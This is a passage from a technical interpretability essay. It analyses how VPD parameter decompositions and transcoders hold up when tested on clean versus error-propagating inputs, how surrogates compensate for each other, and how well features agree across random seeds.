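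Bushnaq and colleagues ran into this problem. They measure how well the model works when the importance values themselves serve as masks, that is, with r = 0 everywhere. This seems the most natural test, because it keeps exactly what the method identifies as important. The loss is 2.99, worse than with random masks. They report that including these masks in the training loss makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial to achieve, but that this wouldn't mean the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

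This is likely because the importance network receives all the activations and can set thousands of masks for each token. If the masks used in a run are fully predictable, the network can output values that make the pieces produce the right answer, whether or not the original model uses those pieces that way. Random masks prevent most of this because they make the strength of each unimportant piece unpredictable. Adversarial masks prevent more of it because the optimizer searches for mask combinations under which the pieces no longer produce that answer.

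Training on the kind of intervention used in the test isn't always a mistake. It depends on whether the surrogate can pass the test without copying the original model. With one fixed mask per token, it evidently can. This is much harder with a huge and varied family of masks, though the 160-step attacks show that VPD's training left many combinations uncovered. A researcher who only needs to predict one fixed kind of edit has good reason to train on it.

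Results from Geiger and colleagues show how narrow the benefit can be. In the digit puzzle, their successful network trained on swaps both within the same grid position and between different positions. A version trained only on swaps within the same position agreed with the program after 99.5 percent of swaps on training images, slightly more than the successful network. On test images it agreed after only 16.9 percent, a failure that testing on the training swaps alone would have missed.

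A fairer test would hold out a whole kind of intervention from training. A surrogate trained on random removals could be tested on activation patching, and one trained on swaps could be tested on steering with a large vector. In both cases the target would be the original model's response to the same edit. The held-out kind also must not be used to choose settings. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend the loss under a fresh attack as the main guide for tuning VPD. This is sensible for getting a good decomposition, but the attack is then no longer an independent test of the result.

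## The same surrogates trained and tested on clean and perturbed inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues came close to a held-out test of this kind while comparing VPD with transcoders. They trained transcoders on either clean or perturbed inputs, then tested them on the other kind.

The experiment began as a check on whether an earlier comparison was fair. In that comparison, the researchers had replaced all four MLPs of their 67-million-parameter model with transcoders trained by clean matching, and VPD raised the cross-entropy loss less than the transcoders did at equal sparsity. But VPD trains on the model's final output and those transcoders hadn't, so part of VPD's lead might have come from the objective. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to minimize the KL divergence of the final output. They still had to choose which inputs to give the transcoders.

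### Three protocols

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways to run a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs:

- **Clean-input:** every encoder reads the residual stream of the original model, whatever the earlier transcoders have written.
- **Error-propagating:** every encoder reads the residual stream of the replacement model, which carries the errors of earlier transcoders.
- **Single-layer:** a transcoder replaces one MLP, and the other three stay in place.

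They trained per-layer transcoders in all three ways and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in the first two, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. Then they tested every set under every protocol.

Clean-input training has only one target, the final prediction, to which all four transcoders contribute. It differs from clean matching, which trains each transcoder to match its own layer's output.

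The paper defines the protocols by what the encoders read and doesn't specify what the attention parts read. In the error-propagating protocol they presumably read the altered stream, as in any ordinary replacement model. The clean-input protocol is ambiguous. If attention also reads clean values there, errors never pass through another layer, and the stream at the end of the model is simply

h_final + Σₖ [Sₖ(hₖ) − mₖ(hₖ)],

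the clean value plus the sum of the four transcoders' errors. If attention reads the altered stream, early errors also reach the output through later attention layers. In both cases, the final prediction depends on what the transcoders write in combination, so one can make up for another even though none of them ever reads a perturbed value.

### Matched and mismatched scores

The table gives the cross-entropy degradation for per-layer transcoders and for VPD. Ranges cover different settings, such as the number of active features.

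| Surrogate | Tested on error-carrying inputs | Tested on clean inputs | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on error-carrying inputs | 0.32 at best | about 1.6–2.2 | no figure given |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | about 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | no figure given |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 (all four in place) | no separate figure | 0.13–0.19 |
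| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A degradation of δ multiplies perplexity by e^δ. The best clean-trained transcoders multiply perplexity by about 1.2 on clean inputs, but by 18 to 33 on inputs containing each other's errors. Transcoders trained with errors do well on the inputs they trained on, but multiply perplexity by 5 to 9 on clean ones. CLTs showed the same pattern. Across all the transcoders, the score was 3 to 20 times as high when the training and test inputs were mismatched as when they matched.

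The paper gives one range for all four single-layer transcoders and attributes it to errors that accumulate from other layers, so the range was probably measured with the error-propagating protocol.

### Why a perfect copy would score alike

If every surrogate computes exactly what its layer computes, the replacement model's residual stream always matches the original model's. The encoders then receive the same inputs under all three protocols, and the degradation is zero in each. So if a set of surrogates scores very differently under two protocols, at least one surrogate does not copy its layer well on the inputs from one of those protocols.

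A small example shows how output training can lead to this. Suppose the stream starts at h. The first layer adds its input to the stream, which gives 2h, and the second does the same, which gives 4h. Two surrogates replace these layers, and they add a times and b times their inputs. If errors propagate, the output is (1 + a)(1 + b)h. On clean inputs, the second surrogate receives 2h, so the output is (1 + a + 2b)h.

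The original layers correspond to a = b = 1, which gives 4h under both protocols. But training on clean inputs only requires a + 2b = 3. The pair a = −1, b = 2 satisfies this, but if errors propagate, the middle value is 0 and so is the output. Training with errors requires (1 + a)(1 + b) = 4. The pair a = 0, b = 3 satisfies this but gives 7h on clean inputs.

Surrogates can score similarly under two protocols and still be poor copies of the original layers. With a = 3 and b = 0, the first surrogate makes the whole change to h and the second adds nothing, so the output is 4h whether or not errors propagate. The single-layer protocol reveals the problem, because the first surrogate followed by the original second layer gives 8h instead of 4h. Training one layer at a time rules out all of these false solutions, because each surrogate has to produce the right output when the other layers are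 original.

### Compensation or unfamiliar inputs?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with errors learn both what each MLP does and how to account for the systematic errors of the transcoders before them. They call this a compensatory strategy, and they think it is why these transcoders fail when those errors are absent.

The scores fit this reading, but they don't prove it. A transcoder trained only on ĥ has never seen h, and one trained only on h has never seen ĥ. A sparse surrogate might do badly on any input unlike its training data, even if it has learned nothing about other surrogates' errors. For a transcoder trained with errors and tested on clean inputs, we can write

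S(h) = m(h) + c(h) + r(h),

where c is a learned correction and r is ordinary error on an unfamiliar input. The rise in loss depends on the sum of c and r and gives no way to separate them.

Surrogates that cannot compensate can still show a large gap. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B one layer at a time on clean activations, so no autoencoder could learn to correct for another. They then replaced the residual stream at four to seven layers of the model. In their version, a linear map plus a constant predicts each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer's, and the autoencoder learns only the remainder:

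r = h(next) − (A·h(previous) + c).

The loss rose by 0.026 to 0.058 with clean inputs, and by 0.743 to 1.093 when each autoencoder received the outputs of the earlier ones.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Each autoencoder overwrites the whole residual stream, so in the clean test only the last reconstruction should reach the output. In the perturbed test, even an autoencoder that handled perturbed inputs perfectly could not recover information lost at earlier stages. Still, the comparison shows that a large gap between clean and perturbed inputs can arise without learned compensation.

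Some evidence also suggests that keeping inputs closer to the training data helps. When an upstream error changes a later activation as the linear map predicts, ReSAE subtracts that change before passing the activation to the autoencoder. Ordinary autoencoders, which lack this step, raised the loss by 1.591 to 2.371 in the same test, about twice as much as ReSAE. But ReSAE was also better on clean inputs, so familiar inputs may account for only part of the difference. In the smaller model Pythia 1.4B, ReSAE did worse than ordinary autoencoders on inputs containing upstream errors when both used 40 active features, and did better only at 160.

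The best evidence for the compensation reading comes from two sets of transcoders in Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment. They trained both sets only on clean inputs with the same KL loss, one set jointly and the other layer by layer, so neither had seen another transcoder's errors. With all four transcoders in place, the jointly trained set raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 on error-carrying inputs, while the other set raised it by only 0.56 to 0.99. If unfamiliar inputs were the only problem, the increases should have been similar, so joint training evidently made the transcoders depend on each other.

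It is less clear that the surrogates depend on each other by correcting each other's errors. Suppose the first surrogate in the example above can't get beyond a = 0.6. Clean-input training then gives b = 1.2, a mild correction for the shortfall. If errors propagate, the output is 1.6 × 2.2 = 3.52 times h, which is closer to the right answer than the 3.2 that a faithful b = 1 would give. Correcting for a constant shortfall therefore helps under both protocols, so a loss increase of 3 needs another explanation.

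The jointly trained transcoders may write values that bear little relation to the original layers' outputs and add up correctly only at the end, like the pair −1 and 2. The KL loss allows this, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons showed. Once such values enter the stream, the next encoder receives an input very far from anything in its training data. Both explanations would then be partly right, since the inputs would be so unfamiliar because joint training had left the middle of the network unconstrained.

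Transcoders trained with errors have no matching control, so it is less certain why they fail on clean inputs. They could have learned to correct the errors, or to use a different scale or encoding for the intermediate values.

Two further measurements would help to separate these causes:

- One could compare S(ĥ) with m(ĥ) on the perturbed inputs that the transcoder trained on. Nothing is unfamiliar there, so a large gap would have to come from limited capacity or from a learned departure from the layer. If the departure moves the final prediction towards the correct one, it is compensation.
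- One could train a second transcoder by response matching on the same perturbed inputs, with the upstream transcoders frozen, and then test it on clean ones. It would have the same unfamiliar inputs but no reason to compensate. If it failed just as badly, compensation would be an unnecessary explanation.

A set of transcoders that raises the loss by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs doesn't describe what the original layers normally do, because clean inputs are what those layers receive on ordinary text. This is true whether the set learned corrections, a private code or nothing useful about clean inputs. It is less serious if a clean-trained transcoder breaks down on its neighbors' errors, because it might still describe its layer well on ordinary text, although joint training doesn't guarantee this.

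### How far errors add up

Transcoders trained one layer at a time degraded least when tested under a protocol other than the one they were trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to errors accumulating from other layers, which these transcoders never learned to handle. But most of that loss is about what four separate errors would add up to.

Poduval and colleagues measure this with *overinteraction*, the rise in loss when all the selected layers are replaced together minus the sum of the rises when each is replaced alone. A value near zero means the joint effect is predictable from the separate ones. Replacing one layer with a single-layer transcoder raises the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, so replacing four should raise it by 0.52 to 0.76. Replacing four together raises it by 0.56 to 0.99. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same transcoders, the overinteraction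 is only 0.04 to 0.23.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study layers separately and then combine the results, but the model has only four layers. In a model with 30 or more, errors would make a complete replacement model inaccurate even if they only added up, and any compounding would occur across more layers.

### Why VPD's scores barely change

VPD degraded by nearly the same amount under all three protocols. Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons. First, VPD's training partially removes random sets of pieces from random sets of matrices, and each protocol resembles some of these combinations. Second, a masked layer performs part of the original computation instead of imitating it with a different kind of function.

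Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. A transcoder trained on randomly mixed models would have the varied training without the original weights. If it were equally stable, the varied training would explain most of the stability.

The way VPD selects its pieces may also help. A transcoder's encoder computes which features are active from its own input, so a perturbed input can switch on the wrong ones. VPD selects pieces using importance values, which a separate network computes from the original model's activations. If the test kept this arrangement, VPD selected its pieces using clean activations even when its layers received perturbed inputs.

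A stable surrogate isn't necessarily accurate. When only one MLP is replaced, VPD's degradation of 0.32 to 0.42 is about twice that of the transcoders trained for this setting. On clean inputs, degradation was 0.23 for transcoders with 16 active features and 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues regard these gaps as an expected consequence of faithfulness, because a surrogate that adapts to one pattern of errors will outperform one that doesn't. That explains the clean-input result reasonably well, but not the single-layer result, where a transcoder has no other surrogate's errors to adapt to.

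The flat profile is also a little odd. A perfect copy scores alike everywhere because it has no error. An imperfect copy with a separate small error in each layer should do better when it replaces one layer than when it replaces four, as the single-layer transcoders did. If one VPD layer really costs at least 0.32 on average, four should cost about 1.3, but together they cost 0.42 at most. Either the errors of different layers overlap heavily or they partly cancel. Without figures for individual layers, it is hard to know which. (The scores are also higher than expected. Elsewhere in the paper, keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero in all 24 matrices raises the loss by 0.23, and the protocol test replaces only the MLPs. The appendix doesn't comment on the difference.)

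VPD keeps intermediate activations fairly close to the original model's, although it doesn't train on them. With random masks, their squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version that also trained on them. With the importance values as masks, the error was 0.85.

### VPD against transcoders in other respects

VPD had lower degradation than transcoders trained by clean matching at equal sparsity, whether Bushnaq and colleagues measured sparsity by active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP (VPD uses two matrices for each) or total active parameters. When the transcoders were also trained on the output, VPD no longer led on all three measures. In a post announcing the work, they describe VPD as comparing "somewhat favourably" with transcoders, which seems fair.

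VPD's clearest advantage is that it shows less *feature splitting*, in which a larger surrogate divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half to four times the usual number of pieces, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used almost all their features. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57 percent had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For the smallest and largest versions of VPD, the figure was 2.7 percent.

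As with the lookup table discussed earlier, splitting would fail under random masks, which would switch on several of the narrow pieces at once.

They also tested how coherent the features were. A language model had to pick out the one text that didn't activate a feature from several that did, and guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained by clean matching, and better than transcoders trained on the output. This result depends on ignoring importance values below 0.1, which improved VPD's scores drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the cutoff by saying that it hardly affects the model's predictions, since the loss is 2.95 with it and 2.94 without.

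### Agreement between random seeds

If a method finds the real parts of a network, one might expect it to find the same parts when training starts from different random values. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method five times. For two runs with feature directions a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, they calculated

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ),

which finds the closest match in the second run for each feature in the first and averages the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means that every feature has an exact counterpart.

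| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean matching | 0.81 |
| CLTs, clean matching | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the output | 0.44 |
| CLTs, trained on the output | 0.35 |
| VPD, the two vectors of each piece | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD's vectors before training | 0.13 |

Whole pieces of VPD score lower than their vectors because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their vectors. A piece matches only if it both reads and writes in the same directions as its counterpart. (For whole pieces, the score before training is 0.01.)

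The main difference is between training objectives. A target at every layer gives much more repeatable features than a target at the end of the network, including in VPD. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs trained only on KL divergence also have less repeatable features.

Bushnaq and colleagues' list of training runs shows that the output-trained per-layer transcoders with a score of 0.44 were trained one layer at a time. This kind of training gave the most robust transcoders in the protocol experiment. These transcoders had no others to compensate for, so learning different ways to compensate can't explain why their features vary between seeds. The features may vary because many different sets of directions affect the final prediction in almost the same way.

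Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. Neural networks may be easy to train because many different solutions work equally well, and there may also be many equally faithful ways to divide a network into parts. They consider agreement between seeds desirable, all else equal, but less important than mechanistic faithfulness.

This position is convenient for a method that scores 0.28 to 0.52, but it is also sound. A high score shows that the objective and the data largely determine the features, but they can be the wrong features, as happens with squared error when the network ignores a large direction. A low score is more of a problem for presenting a feature as a real part of the model, since another run might not contain it, than for predicting how the model responds to an edit, provided that different runs make the same predictions. The paper doesn't test whether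 they do.

### One small model and one loss

All of these results come from one four-layer model, which is far smaller than the largest models that researchers study with transcoders. Decomposition was limited to its 28 million non-embedding parameters. Brittleness might get worse in deeper models because they depend on more surrogates, or it might shrink if larger transcoders pass on smaller errors.

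Bushnaq and colleagues were comparing their own method, VPD, with its rivals, and they trained it on far more data than the transcoders. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each), while the transcoders trained on 500 million. More training would probably improve the transcoders' matched scores, but it could make their mismatched scores better or worse.

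The experiment varies the transcoders' inputs and whether the transcoders are trained together, but it always uses the same loss. Its results therefore don't apply directly to standard transcoders, which are trained by clean matching. The first comparison with VPD includes standard transcoders, but the appendix doesn't give their scores under the different protocols. No transcoders were trained by corrective matching or, more importantly, by response matching.

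The tests also measure only how well the replacement models predict ordinary text. Swapping layers is a fairly severe intervention, but nobody edited individual features and compared the replacement model's response with the original model's. The transcoders trained one layer at a time could score well under every protocol and still respond wrongly when a researcher doubles a feature or sets it to zero.
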